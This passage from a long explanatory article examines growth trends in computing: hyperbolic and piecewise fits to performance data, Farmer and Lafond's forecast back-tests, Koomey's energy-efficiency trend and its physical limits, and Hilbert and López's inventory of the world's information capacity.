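Here α sets the level, β the speed of growth, and λ the shape of the curve. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes an ordinary exponential, e^(α + βt). Growth is slower than exponential when λ is positive and superexponential when it is negative. Differentiating the formula gives dy/dt = βy^(1−λ), which is Ord's equation for hyperbolic growth when λ is negative.

The doubling time then shrinks by about 0.693 × |λ| years every year. If λ is −0.05, for example, it shrinks by 13 days a year, so a doubling time of two years would reach zero after 58 years, when y would become infinite.

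Nagy and colleagues also allowed for correlated errors, because machines built around the same time often share a technology and so tend to lie on the same side of the trend. They assumed that the correlation between two machines' errors decays as e^(−d/ρ), where d is the number of years between the machines and ρ is a constant estimated from the data. If ρ were five years, the errors of two machines built five years apart would have a correlation of 0.37. Ignoring this correlation would treat neighboring machines as more independent than they are and make the result look too certain.

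Even with this allowance, λ was negative and statistically significant in all six series. A plain exponential therefore does not describe the whole period, and the doubling times have shortened. This contradicts Koh and Magee's conclusion about the curve's shape, but not their finding that progress had yet to level off. The evidence is stronger than that for Kurzweil's chart, because the study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and anyone can download the data. But all six series contain only record values, so some of the bend could come from better coverage of recent machines.

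### Curves that agree about the past

Nagy and colleagues compared three possible replacements for the rejected exponential, which were the hyperbolic curve, Kurzweil's double exponential and a piecewise exponential. The piecewise exponential has one growth rate before a break, such as Nordhaus's wartime break, and another after it. They estimated the date of the break from the data, because a person who picks the segments by eye can make them support almost any conclusion.

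A curve with more adjustable numbers will usually fit better, so they used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which charges for each one:

BIC = k × ln n − 2 × ln L

In this formula, k is the number of adjustable values, n is the number of data points and L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the data are under the fitted curve. Lower scores are better. The exponential had four adjustable values, the hyperbolic and double exponential curves had five, and the piecewise exponential had six. With 30 data points, an extra adjustable value improves the score only if it raises ln L by more than about 1.7.

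The piecewise exponential did better than the hyperbolic curve on five of the six series, all except bandwidth without cost. The double exponential did worse than the hyperbolic curve on four. The differences were too small to establish a ranking, so the data neither confirm Kurzweil's curve nor rule it out.

A further test favored the piecewise exponential over the plain one in all six series. The standard version of this test favors the piecewise curve too readily when the break date is also chosen to fit the data, but the result for λ does not depend on this test.

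An invented example shows why such curves are hard to tell apart. In it, the doubling time of a hyperbolic curve falls steadily from four years in 1900 to two years in 2000. The other three curves below have the same values as this one in 1900 and 2000, and the double and piecewise exponentials also match it in 1950.

| Curve | Largest gap from the hyperbolic curve, 1900–2000 | Growth, 2000–2050 |
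|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | – | 27 billion-fold |
| Double exponential | About 12% | 400 million-fold |
| Piecewise exponential | Factor of 2 | 1.3 million-fold |
| Plain exponential | Factor of 8 | 165,000-fold |

Figures for early machines are often wrong by a factor of two or three, so no realistic data set could separate the top two curves, and even the third would be hard to rule out. Yet fifty years later the top two differ by a factor of almost 70, and the first and third by more than 20,000. The data determine the overall rise and roughly how much it bends, but a forecast also depends on how the bend changes, which is hard to estimate from a century of scattered points.

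The hyperbolic curve in this example is infinite by 2100, so no real machines could follow it that far. Nagy and colleagues calculated when the curve for each series would become infinite but found the uncertainties too large for the dates to be meaningful. They cite an older example from 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population and found that it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within a decade, and the population on that date was about 8.3 billion.

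Nagy and colleagues also proposed a mechanism that could produce their formula. If an innovation arrives only when the last of many separate requirements is met, its arrival time follows one of three standard statistical distributions. With an added assumption about cost, these correspond to negative, zero and positive λ. Because the mechanism allows all three, it doesn't explain why λ was negative in every series or give a reason to expect the acceleration to continue.

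Newer data soon showed that the earlier trends had not all continued. In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014), Rieber and Luke Muehlhauser extended some of Koh and Magee's data. MIPS per dollar was still growing exponentially, but the prices of memory chips and hard disks were falling more slowly than before. They also checked a chart of processor clock speeds in Kurzweil's 2005 book, which used a 2002 industry roadmap to extend the trend to 2016. Actual speeds fell far short because their exponential growth had stopped in 2004.

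Some breaks are real, though, and recognizing one can improve a forecast. Amaya and Magee (2008), in *The Progress in Wireless Data Transport*, found that the fastest wireless data rates grew by 5 percent a year until 1979 and by 51 percent a year afterward, in logarithmic terms. The change came when engineers began dividing coverage into small cells. From the later rate, they expected about 10 gigabits per second by 2015. A Wi-Fi standard approved in 2013 allowed up to about 7 gigabits per second. A single exponential fitted to their whole record would have given a forecast roughly a thousand times lower than theirs. Their break had a known cause and decades of data after it, which may not be true of a break chosen only by a computer.

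### Back-tests on 53 technologies

A plain exponential may still give useful forecasts over a few decades, even if it is wrong over a century. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured the errors of such forecasts. They started with cost data for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Most of these are chemicals. Only four are computing or electronic hardware: transistors, memory chips, hard disks and laser diodes.

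Their model is a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change (the drift) and n is a random shock. If transistors cost 20 percent more than the trend this year, a line fitted by regression predicts that their cost will return to the trend next year, whereas the random walk starts from the actual cost and carries the whole gap forward. Shocks therefore accumulate, and forecasts become less certain the further ahead they reach.

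If the shocks are independent and their standard deviation K is known, the variance of the forecast error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The first term, τ, comes from future shocks, which would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The second, τ²/m, comes from misjudging the drift. It grows with the square of the horizon, because a wrong rate does more harm every year, and it shrinks as the record gets longer.

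To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond started from each possible past year, estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes and forecast every later year on record. This gave 6,391 forecasts, reaching up to 20 years ahead. Many overlap, so the researchers also ran the same procedure on simulated data to see how much the results could vary by chance.

The errors grew with the horizon at about the rate the formula predicts. But the average squared error was about twice as large, because the shocks were not independent. A year of unusually fast progress tended to precede another. Farmer and Lafond therefore let a fraction θ of each year's shock carry over into the next year's change, which gives a longer formula for the variance:

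K²/(1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + 2θ(m−1)/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)]

With θ at 0.63, the formula matched the size of the errors at almost every horizon, as well as their distribution. But this value was chosen to fit the errors, so the overall match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction made in advance would be. Estimating θ from the individual technologies instead gave an average of only 0.25, which made the predicted errors too small. The correction works in practice, but correlated shocks may not fully explain the errors.

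As expected, forecast errors kept shrinking as the researchers lengthened the record from 4 yearly changes to 16. This suggests that old data were still useful and that growth rates did not usually drift far.

Up to 11 years ahead, the forecasts showed no significant bias. Beyond that, progress tended to be slower than predicted. If growth were superexponential, progress would instead be faster than a constant rate predicts. Both results can be true, because Farmer and Lafond's technologies are mostly not computers and their records are much shorter. They suggest that a constant exponential may be a reasonable approximation for computers over spans of 50 years or less.

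The back-tests probably make forecasting look somewhat easier than it is, because the researchers used each technology's full record to decide whether it had improved enough to include. A forecaster at the time would not have had that full record. Nuclear power, whose cost rose, was among the technologies they dropped.

### From a 20-year record to a forecast range

Farmer and Lafond's estimates for transistors can show how wide a forecast's range of error should be. The natural logarithm of a transistor's cost fell by an average of 0.50 a year, so the cost halved about every 17 months. The yearly shocks had a standard deviation of 0.24. Suppose a forecaster has 20 yearly changes with this average and standard deviation and wants to know how many more transistors a dollar will buy in 10 and in 30 years.

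| Step | 10 years ahead | 30 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Future shocks, τ | 10 | 30 |
| Error in the drift, τ²/20 | 5 | 45 |
| Sum | 15 | 75 |
| Same, with correlated shocks (θ = 0.63) | 27.0 | 138.4 |
| Variance (multiplied by 0.24²) | 1.55 | 7.97 |
| Standard error of the logarithm | 1.25 | 2.82 |
| Central forecast, transistors per dollar | 148-fold | 3.3 million-fold |
| 95 percent range | 11-fold to 2,000-fold | 8,900-fold to 1.2 billion-fold |

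The central forecasts are e^(0.50 × 10) and e^(0.50 × 30). To find the range, the forecaster multiplies the standard error by 2.09, the value from Student's t-distribution for 20 observations, and converts the product back from logarithms. The product is 2.61 at 10 years, which converts to a factor of 13.6 in either direction, and 5.91 at 30 years, which converts to a factor of almost 370.

The 30-year forecast is so uncertain mainly because of error in the estimated drift, which accounts for a third of the forecast variance at 10 years and 60 percent at 30. A 40-year record would narrow the 30-year range, but it would still run from 27,000-fold to 400 million-fold, a factor of about 15,000.

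Even the lower end of this wide range means that transistors get thousands of times cheaper, so the forecast strongly supports a large improvement. It gives much less support to a particular date. At the central rate, a factor of 370 equals almost 12 years of progress, so this method is far too imprecise to predict the exact year of a milestone 30 years away.

The real uncertainty is probably larger still. The main back-test did not extend to thirty years, and its long forecasts were already too optimistic. Transistors also improved unusually steadily. Across the 53 technologies, those that improved faster tended to have larger shocks, and a typical technology improving as fast as transistors would have a standard deviation of about 0.40, compared with 0.24 for transistors.

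### Other forecasting tests

Tests like Farmer and Lafond's are uncommon. For their review, Tsai and colleagues read 327 papers on technology forecasting in full and kept only the 25 that met their criteria. One criterion was a test of the forecasting method on held-back data. In one of the 25, Bailey and co-authors (2012) compared six methods on 62 technologies. They found that at long horizons, cumulative production predicted prices better than the passage of time did. Wright's law describes this link between production and cost, with each doubling of cumulative production cutting the cost by the same percentage.

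A 2013 study by Nagy, Farmer and others found little difference in performance between Wright's law and Moore's law. MIT News quoted an outside engineer, Erin Baker, who called it surprising that the two laws fit past data equally well. Algebra explains much of this similarity. Under Wright's law, cost is proportional to x^(−w), where x is cumulative production and w is a constant. If x grows as e^(gt), cost falls as e^(−wgt), which is the exponential decline over time that Moore's law predicts. The two laws give different forecasts only when production stops growing at a steady rate.

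Sood and co-authors (2012) held back the last five years of data on 25 technologies to test forecasts. Their model, in which performance jumps and then stays level, predicted those years with smaller errors than Moore's law or several S-curves. The components M'Hamdi and Jeong studied also improved in bursts. When the frontier advanced by more than 26 percent in one year, that year accounted for an average of 79 percent of the logarithmic improvement over the three-year window it began. Steady growth would give 33 percent. Some of the difference comes from the method, because every window starts with a large gain and a frontier that can't fall will stay flat after a lucky year.

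M'Hamdi and Jeong then tried to forecast the bursts for 204 measures of performance. Some of their models used only the history of the frontier, while others added 20 indicators, such as the mix of products on sale and the competition between manufacturers. The indicators did not improve forecasts on later data. Farmer and Lafond had hoped that information on production, research spending and patents would improve on simple extrapolation. M'Hamdi and Jeong didn't test those, but their result suggests that more data about an industry won't necessarily help.

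Recent work on AI mostly compares how well different curves fit past data. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025) fitted several curves to measures of AI development and found that a chain of S-curves fitted best, while a plain exponential fitted worse than even a single S-curve. The paper presents this as strong evidence against continued exponential growth. But a chain of S-curves can fit almost any history of spurts and pauses, and its forecast depends on whether another S-curve will begin, which the fit can't determine.

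*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* has a similar weakness. It fitted an S-curve to the lengths of tasks that 15 leading AI models could complete, with an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. That comparison favors the S-curve, because METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of those lengths, where a twofold miss counts the same for a short task as for a long one. Squared errors in ordinary units depend almost entirely on the few longest tasks. The paper acknowledges that the two fits are not directly comparable and that it did not test its curve on later data. The S-curve had growth starting to slow in June 2025, but AI capabilities have kept growing rapidly since.

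According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), extrapolation assumes continuity and so can't predict breakthroughs or plateaus. Back-tests help forecasters allow for this limitation but don't remove it. Some of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies changed course during the forecast period, and their measured errors include the resulting misses. Their forecast ranges therefore allow for changes about as large and as frequent as those in the past.

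## Koomey's trend in computations per unit of energy

Koomey's law describes growth in the number of computations a computer performs per unit of electricity. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and his group found that this number doubled about every 1.57 years between 1946 and 2009. Growth had already slowed by the time they published, but the slowdown was hard to see because the long-term trend fit the data closely. Erasing information requires a minimum amount of energy under the laws of physics, so it is possible to estimate when the trend must end.

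### How Koomey's group measured efficiency

The measure is the number of computations a machine performs in an hour at full load, divided by the kilowatt-hours it uses in that hour. *Assessing Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computation over Time* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2009) lists the speed and power draw of every machine in its data set. ENIAC performed 18 computations per second on Nordhaus's scale and drew 150 kilowatts, or 437 computations per kilowatt-hour. A Dell desktop from 2009 performed 18 billion per second on 74 watts, about two trillion times as many computations per kilowatt-hour.

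Koomey's group used Nordhaus's speeds for the machines he had rated. For about 40 others, it scaled the speed of a similar machine that Nordhaus had rated, mostly using the two machines' theoretical ratings. Six machines also had scores on real test programs, and using the theoretical ratings instead would have changed their speeds by at most 20 percent.

The group used only measured power, because the rating printed on a computer's power supply is typically two to three times what the machine draws. Most of the early figures came from old surveys by a US Army laboratory. Koomey measured some home computers himself, and he put newer PCs under load by opening 15 browser windows in quick succession. The group used rougher figures for some machines. For several PCs it used the highest power during start-up, and for a handful from around 2001 it added 20 watts to the idle power.

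A straight line fitted to the logarithms of computations per unit of energy for 76 machines had an R² of 0.983. The table also shows fits for shorter periods, with ranges calculated from the report's regression output. A machine from a year on the boundary between two periods is counted in both.

| Period | Machines | Doubling time | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–1958 | 10 | 1.35 years | 0.9–2.4 years |
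| 1958–1963 | 19 | 1.18 years | 0.6–463 years |
| 1963–1981 | 5 | 1.55 years | 1.1–2.5 years |
| 1981–2009 | 45 | 1.53 years | 1.4–1.6 years |
| 1946–2009 | 76 | 1.57 years | 1.5–1.6 years |

The long-run average is well supported, but the evidence for a steady rate is much weaker. Only five machines cover the 18 years from 1963 to 1981. From 1958 to 1963, when vacuum-tube and transistor machines were sold side by side, the most and least efficient machines differed about a hundredfold, so the rate in those years is almost impossible to estimate from the data. Even in the full fit, a typical machine's efficiency differs from the trend line by a factor of 3.4. The R² is high because the data span twelve powers of ten.

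Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011) published the result in a history journal as *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, with funding from Microsoft and Intel. They pointed out that the measure ignores idle time, although business servers ran near full load only 5 to 15 percent of the time. It also counts only the machine's own power, not the power used to cool the building. This omission can be large. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that less than half of the power in an AI data center goes to the chips. If the excluded share of power stays constant, the omission affects the level of efficiency but not its doubling time.

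### Dennard scaling and the slowdown after 2000

For most of the microchip era, efficiency improved because transistors shrank. The engineer Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the rules in 1974. Suppose that engineers make every dimension of a transistor 30 percent smaller and lower its voltage by 30 percent too:

1. The transistor takes up half the area, since 0.7 × 0.7 is about 0.5.
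2. Its capacitance C, the charge it holds per volt, falls to 0.7 of the old value.
3. The energy to switch it is proportional to CV², where V is the voltage, so it falls to 0.7³, or about a third.
4. It switches 1.4 times as fast, so its power falls by half.
5. Twice as many transistors fit on the same area at half the power each, so the chip gets no hotter.

Under Dennard scaling, each generation of transistors allows 2.8 times as many switches per joule. If a generation takes two years, efficiency doubles every 16 months. Dennard scaling can't explain the whole trend since 1946, because vacuum-tube computers became more efficient for other reasons, including lower currents and smaller tubes.

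The scaling ended because engineers could not keep lowering the voltage. Some current leaks through a transistor even when it is off. At room temperature, lowering the voltage at which it turns on by 60 millivolts increases the leakage at least tenfold. By about 2005, leakage had become so large that voltages stayed near one volt. At a fixed voltage, shrinking transistors by 30 percent saves only 30 percent of the switching energy, so at two years per generation, computations per unit of energy double every four years. The chip also gets hotter if its clock speed keeps rising, which is why clock speeds stalled.

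Koomey later found a doubling time of 2.6 years for the period after 2000, a result he and Sam Naffziger of the chip maker AMD published in the magazine Electronic Design in 2016. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, Koomey explained that he had re-analyzed the 2011 data and that new AMD figures for 2008–2016 lay almost exactly on the slower trend. He dated the end of Dennard scaling to "2000 or so", earlier than most accounts do.

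The table of machines from 2009 shows the slowdown. That year's Dell desktop was ten times as efficient as a Gateway desktop from 2000, a doubling every 2.7 years. Yet the group expected the 1.6-year trend to continue and thought the industry could beat it. Fitting a single trend line to all 63 years of data had given too little weight to the last nine years.

Koomey and Naffziger calculated that the old rate gives a 100-fold improvement over ten years and the new one only 16-fold. They rounded the doubling times to 1.5 and 2.5 years. With 1.57 and 2.6 years, the figures are 83-fold and 14-fold.

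They argued that efficiency in typical use mattered more for laptops, which run at full speed only 1 to 2 percent of the time. By this measure, AMD's laptop chips had doubled in efficiency every 1.7 years since 2008, mostly by using less power when idle. They forecast a doubling every 1.5 years for 2008–2020 as a whole. AMD later reported a 31.7-fold gain for 2014–2020, or a doubling every 1.2 years, so the forecast held up well. But the gains from cutting idle power run out as it approaches zero, and they don't help AI chips that run around the clock.

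### Estimates up to 2026

The energy efficiency of graphics chips has improved at about the slower rate. *Trends in machine learning hardware*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives doubling times of 3.0 years for chips built for machine learning and 2.7 years for graphics chips in general. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years for leading AI chips. Choosing only leading chips may explain part of the difference.

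The group's newest figures are inconsistent. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), updated in November, puts the improvement at 40 percent a year and the doubling time at 2.7 years, but growth of 40 percent a year means doubling every 2.1 years. Doubling every 2.7 years corresponds to growth of 29 percent a year. In the page's own example, Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, which is a doubling every 2.5 years, between the other two rates.

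The energy efficiency of leading supercomputers has nearly stopped improving by one standard measure. The Green500 list ranks supercomputers by the 64-bit operations they perform per second for each watt. The leader performed 0.36 billion in November 2007 and 62.7 billion in June 2022, a doubling every two years. According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), the leader in June 2026 was KAIROS, a French machine, at 73.3 billion, a gain of 17 percent in four years. El Capitan, a far larger American machine, reached 60.9 billion, according to insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025).

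The top three machines on the June 2026 list all use the same Nvidia chip, which belongs to the H100's generation. Chipmakers have since concentrated on the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses, so the stall in 64-bit efficiency is probably weak evidence about AI chips. Supercomputer owners are also replacing machines slowly. TOP500 (2026) counted only 27 new systems among the 500 fastest in November, the fewest ever.

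The fastest of them, LineShine in China, uses ordinary processors without graphics chips. Cozma (2026), in *TOP500 at ISC’26*, quotes a speed of 60.3 trillion 64-bit operations per second at 690 watts for LineShine's LX2 processor, or 87 billion per watt. This is a peak figure for the processor alone, so it isn't comparable with the Green500's measurements of whole machines.

### The Landauer limit

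In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information must release heat. A stored bit can be in either of two states, so its entropy, a measure of the number of possible states, is k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Erasing the bit puts it in one known state, with an entropy of zero. By the second law of thermodynamics total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Heat Q released at temperature T adds entropy of Q/T, which gives

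Q ≥ kT ln 2

Boltzmann's constant is 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, so at room temperature (20°C, or 293 kelvin) the limit is 2.8 × 10^−21 joules per erased bit. Experiments have confirmed this limit.

Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule. Each operation uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules, enough to erase 250 million bits at Landauer's limit. The room left for improvement depends on how many bits the chip erases per operation, which nobody knows exactly. The table uses three assumptions about this number and counts from 2022.

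| Assumed erasures per operation | Bits | Doublings left | Date at 1.57 years | Date at 2.6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the old 16-bit result | 16 | 23.9 | 2060 | 2084 |
| One per transistor in a simple 16-bit multiplier | 4,800 | 15.7 | 2047 | 2063 |
| One per transistor on the chip in each clock cycle | 148,000 | 10.7 | 2039 | 2050 |

Starting from the B200 would remove less than one doubling. Changing the assumption about erasures moves the date by more than 30 years at the slower rate, so a single "Landauer date" means little unless its author states that assumption.

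In *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), Demaine, Lynch and colleagues estimated that an Intel server processor would reach Landauer's limit in under 18 years if every transistor erased a bit per computation, and within 59 years if only 64 bits were lost. However, the numbers printed in the paper imply smaller gaps between the processor and the limit, of 40-fold and 2.7 billion-fold. These would close in about 8 and 49 years at the older doubling time of 1.57 years, which the paper used. Growth had been slower since 2000, and at 2.6 years per doubling the same gaps would take about 14 and 81 years to close.

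### Why practical limits come first

In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated how much more energy-efficient processors can become using CMOS, the transistor technology in almost all of them today. They added up two uses of energy that the Landauer limit leaves out.

The first is reliability. A transistor that switched at the Landauer limit would flip at random from heat alone, so Ho and colleagues assumed 10 to 350 times as much energy per switch. (They print the limit at 300 kelvin as 4 × 10^−21 joules, which is kT without the factor ln 2, but the error is too small to matter here.)

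The second use of energy is charging the wires that carry signals. The energy needed depends on the wire's length and the square of the voltage. The capacitance of a centimeter of wire has hardly changed since 2007. Sending one bit across a chip takes about four times as much energy as a 16-bit arithmetic operation, and fetching one bit from main memory takes about 30 times as much. Shorter wires and lower voltages would help. Today's chips use about 0.7 volts, and Ho and colleagues considered anything below 0.1 volts unrealistic for a working processor.

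Combining these energy requirements gave a central estimate of about 200 times the H100's efficiency, or 7.7 doublings. Counting from 2022, chips would reach that level in 2034 at the old rate and in 2042 at a doubling every 2.6 years. The standard deviation is a factor of five, which moves the later date by six years either way. The inputs are partly judgments, and the range for wiring alone covers almost five powers of ten. Still, the estimate is more useful than the Landauer dates because it includes energy requirements that engineers already face.

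A 1985 estimate by the physicist Richard Feynman allowed for more improvement. He calculated that computers that use electrons for switching could become 10^11 times as efficient as they were then. Koomey and colleagues put the gain by 2009 at 40,000-fold. The remaining 21 doublings would take until 2042 at the old rate and 2064 at the new one.

A limit on energy efficiency eventually limits the price of computing too. Ho and colleagues put the H100's price at $30,000 and its electricity for five years at $3,000. If chips were free and 200 times as efficient, and electricity cost the same, computing would be about 2,200 times cheaper. That is 11 doublings, which would take until about 2038 at Kurzweil's rate of one every 16 months. After that, his straight-line trend could continue only with cheaper electricity or a different kind of chip.

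### Reversible computing

The Landauer limit applies only to operations that erase information. An ordinary AND gate erases information because three different pairs of inputs all produce an output of 0. A Toffoli gate has three inputs and three outputs, and it flips the third bit only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up holding the AND of the other two, which don't change. Applying the gate again restores the original state, so the gate erases no information.

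Reversible logic saves energy only if the circuit also recovers its electrical charge. Ordinary chips lose the charge's energy as heat at every switch, whereas adiabatic circuits charge and discharge gradually and reuse most of it. The energy lost in each step is roughly inversely proportional to the time the step takes, so cutting the loss tenfold makes each step about ten times slower. A reversible computer would then need many more circuits to do the same work in the same time.

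Reversible computing would also need more memory, because a program has to keep enough of a record to run backward. The program can copy out its answer and then reverse its steps to clear the record, but the record takes up space until then. In Demaine and colleagues' analysis, a standard method for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network needs memory proportional to the square of the number of points, while the fully reversible version needs memory proportional to the cube. For a network of 1,000 points, that is roughly a billion stored numbers instead of a million.

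Researchers at MIT had built processors with adiabatic circuits by 1999, and AMD used a related technique in the clock circuits of processors sold from 2012. Ho and colleagues left such designs out of their estimate because these designs would require substantially redesigning the chip. Reversible computing could therefore push efficiency past both limits, but Koomey's data come only from conventional machines and can't show how quickly efficiency would improve.

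## Hilbert and López's inventory of the world's information capacity

*The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011), published in *Science*, estimates the combined capacity of all the world's devices and media from 1986 to 2007, whereas the trends in the previous sections mostly describe individual machines. It covers 60 analog and digital technologies, from books, vinyl records and X-ray films to hard disks, mobile phones and supercomputers.

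### How the inventory works

For their basic calculation, Hilbert and López multiplied the number of devices of each type by the performance of one device, then added up the results. For storage and computing, the totals are installed capacity, as if every disk were full and every computer ran around the clock. For communication, they counted only the information that people's devices actually received.

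Hilbert and López measured computing in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). Some of their speed data came from John McCallum and William Nordhaus, so the inventory is not an independent check on Nordhaus's trend.

Storage and communication were harder to measure, because a book, a phone call and a film have no obvious common unit. Hilbert and López measured both in "optimally compressed" bits. In the information theory of the mathematician Claude Shannon, one bit is the amount of information that halves the receiver's uncertainty. Anything the receiver could have predicted is redundant, such as the second of two identical film frames. Compression programs remove redundancy, so the size of a file after the best possible compression approximates the information in it.

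Hilbert and López explain the conversion in a two-part methods paper, *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute Information* (2012). They first calculate how many binary digits it would take to reproduce the content, then reduce that number to what the best compression methods of 2007 would have needed. The compression may lose information, as long as a person cannot notice the loss.

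In Hilbert and López's example, a disk can hold one megabyte of video. The best method of 2007 compressed video to a sixtieth of its raw size, while earlier methods compressed it less or not at all.

| Year | Typical compression of video | Information on a 1 MB disk, in 2007 terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | None | 0.017 MB |
| 1993 | 20-fold | 0.33 MB |
| 2000 | 27-fold | 0.45 MB |
| 2007 | 60-fold | 1 MB |

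Better compression alone let the same disk hold 60 times as much video in 2007 as in 1986, or about 21 percent more each year. Video is an extreme case, since sound and text compress much less.

Television in 2000 shows how the whole sum works:

1. The world had 1.6 billion television sets.
2. Each ran for about three hours a day, or 3.9 million seconds a year.
3. An analog color set receives 1.308 million optimally compressed bits per second, so it received about 645 gigabytes in the year.
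4. Multiplying by 1.6 billion sets gives 1.03 × 10^21 bytes, or 1.03 zettabytes. (A zettabyte is 1,000 exabytes, and an exabyte is a billion gigabytes.)

Hilbert and López's own figure is 1.11 zettabytes. The remaining 8 percent could easily come from rounding the viewing time and from digital televisions, which receive more bits per second. Without the 60-fold compression of video, the total would be over 60 zettabytes.

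### The totals and their growth

The table shows the 2007 totals and annual growth rates from the *Science* study and its web page, with doubling times and total growth calculated from those rates.

| | Total in 2007 | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over 21 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computing | 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second | 58% | 18 months | 15,000-fold |
| Two-way telecommunication | 6.5 × 10^19 bytes | 28% | 2.8 years | 180-fold |
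| Storage | 2.9 × 10^20 bytes | 23% | 3.3 years | 77-fold |
| Broadcasting | 1.9 × 10^21 bytes | 6% | 12 years | 3.4-fold |

Broadcasting and telecommunication together total almost 2 × 10^21 bytes. In 2012 Hilbert and López revised some of the figures. They raised their estimate of stored information in 2007 from 295 to 309 exabytes, and the growth rates to 61 percent for computing, 25 percent for storage and 7 percent for broadcasting.

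Because these rates differ so much, a statement that "information" doubles every so many years means little unless it specifies what kind. Even within communication, broadcasting and telecommunication grew at different rates. Broadcasting made up about 97 percent of the bits communicated in 2007, so the combined total grew almost as slowly as broadcasting. If both rates had continued, telecommunication would have caught up around 2025, and the combined total would by then have been growing at 17 percent a year instead of 7. A sum of exponentials with different rates bends upward on a logarithmic chart even though each part grows at a constant percentage rate, and anyone who fits a curve to the total could mistake this for superexponential growth.

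The rates also changed over time. Hilbert (2014), in *How much of the global information and communication explosion is driven by more...*, calculated them for three seven-year periods.

| Growth per year | 1986–1993 | 1993–2000 | 2000–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computing | 47% | 82% | 56% |
| Telecommunication | 8% | 25% | 56% |
| All storage | 29% | 19% | 28% |
| Digital storage only | 59% | 59% | 55% |
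| Broadcasting | 8% | 7% | 7% |

Telecommunication capacity grew by an average of 28 percent a year, but that average is close to the actual rate only in the middle period, from 1993 to 2000. Hilbert also fitted an exponential to total storage, with an R² of 0.995, but the fit has only four data points. Compression statistics were so scarce that he and López made full estimates of storage and communication only for 1986, 1993, 2000 and 2007.

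The growth rate for computing also depends on which computers are counted. The 58 percent rate covers machines that people direct themselves, including PCs, servers, game consoles and phones. Hilbert and López also estimated the capacity of graphics chips, signal processors and the microcontrollers in cars and appliances. The capacity of these specialized chips grew by 86 percent a year, and by 2007 they supplied 97 percent of all the computing capacity in the inventory. Graphics chips had the largest share. Their makers rate them in FLOP/s, so Hilbert and López had to convert the ratings to MIPS, although the two units measure different kinds of work.

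Most of the growth in general-purpose computing came from faster machines. The number of machines grew by 8 percent a year and the speed of the average machine by 49 percent, for a combined growth rate of 61 percent a year. Storage capacity kept growing after 2000 even though the number of storage devices had leveled off at 22 or 23 per person.

### Which assumptions matter most

The compression step has the largest effect on the storage total. Hilbert split the growth in storage into contributions from the number of devices, the raw capacity of each device and compression.

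| Growth per year, 2000–2007 | Devices | Raw capacity per device | Compression | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All storage | −0.3% | −6.9% | +38.0% | +28.2% |
| Digital storage only | +7.3% | +33% | +8.4% | +54.7% |

Without compression, the world's storage capacity would have shrunk by 7 percent a year, or about 40 percent in seven years, even though hard disks were getting much bigger. This is because people were giving up video cassettes. A cassette holds uncompressed video, so it counts as an enormous number of raw digits, which the compression step then divides by about 60. The loss of cassettes removed a great many raw digits but much less information. Most of the 38 percent therefore reflects the switch from tape to digital media rather than better software.

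The estimated growth of total storage depends heavily on how many bits a video cassette is assumed to hold. The growth rate for digital storage is much more reliable because compression contributed only a small part of it.

The choice between installed and used capacity affects the estimates for communication most. If every internet subscription had run at its advertised speed all day in 2007, together they would have carried 13.6 zettabytes that year. Counting only the 1.6 hours a day that people reported being online lowers the figure to 0.9 zettabytes. Measured traffic on the main lines was only about 0.07 zettabytes, roughly one two-hundredth of the advertised capacity. The internet's installed capacity was almost as large as broadcasting's 15.9 zettabytes, but in actual use broadcasting was about 29 times as large as all telecommunication.

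For computing, this choice affects the level much more than the trend. Hilbert and López estimated that people used between 6 and 9 percent of general-purpose capacity throughout the two decades. Even a steady rise from 6 to 9 percent would have added only about two percent a year to growth. Hilbert and López had no reliable data on how full the world's disks were.

Estimating installed capacity from sales records also requires an assumption about how long devices stay in use. Hard disks typically remain in operation for three to seven years, according to *Hard disk drives (HDD)*, a page by IASA, an association of sound and audiovisual archives. This range matters little when capacity grows quickly. If purchases of digital storage capacity grow by 58 percent a year, the last three years' purchases make up about three-quarters of all the capacity ever sold, so assuming a life of seven years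 instead of three raises the installed total by less than 30 percent. The choice of lifetime doesn't affect the growth rate unless lifetimes change over time.

Assumed lifetimes matter more for analog media, whose sales grew slowly. If people buy the same number of tapes every year, doubling the assumed life of a tape doubles the estimated stock. Over 99 percent of stored information was analog in 1986, so the 1986 total is the least certain part of the storage trend. If that total were wrong by a factor of two, the true growth rate could be from 21 to 30 percent a year. Storage may therefore have grown faster or slower than telecommunication, but it clearly grew faster than broadcasting and slower than computing.

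### Capacity, content and meaning

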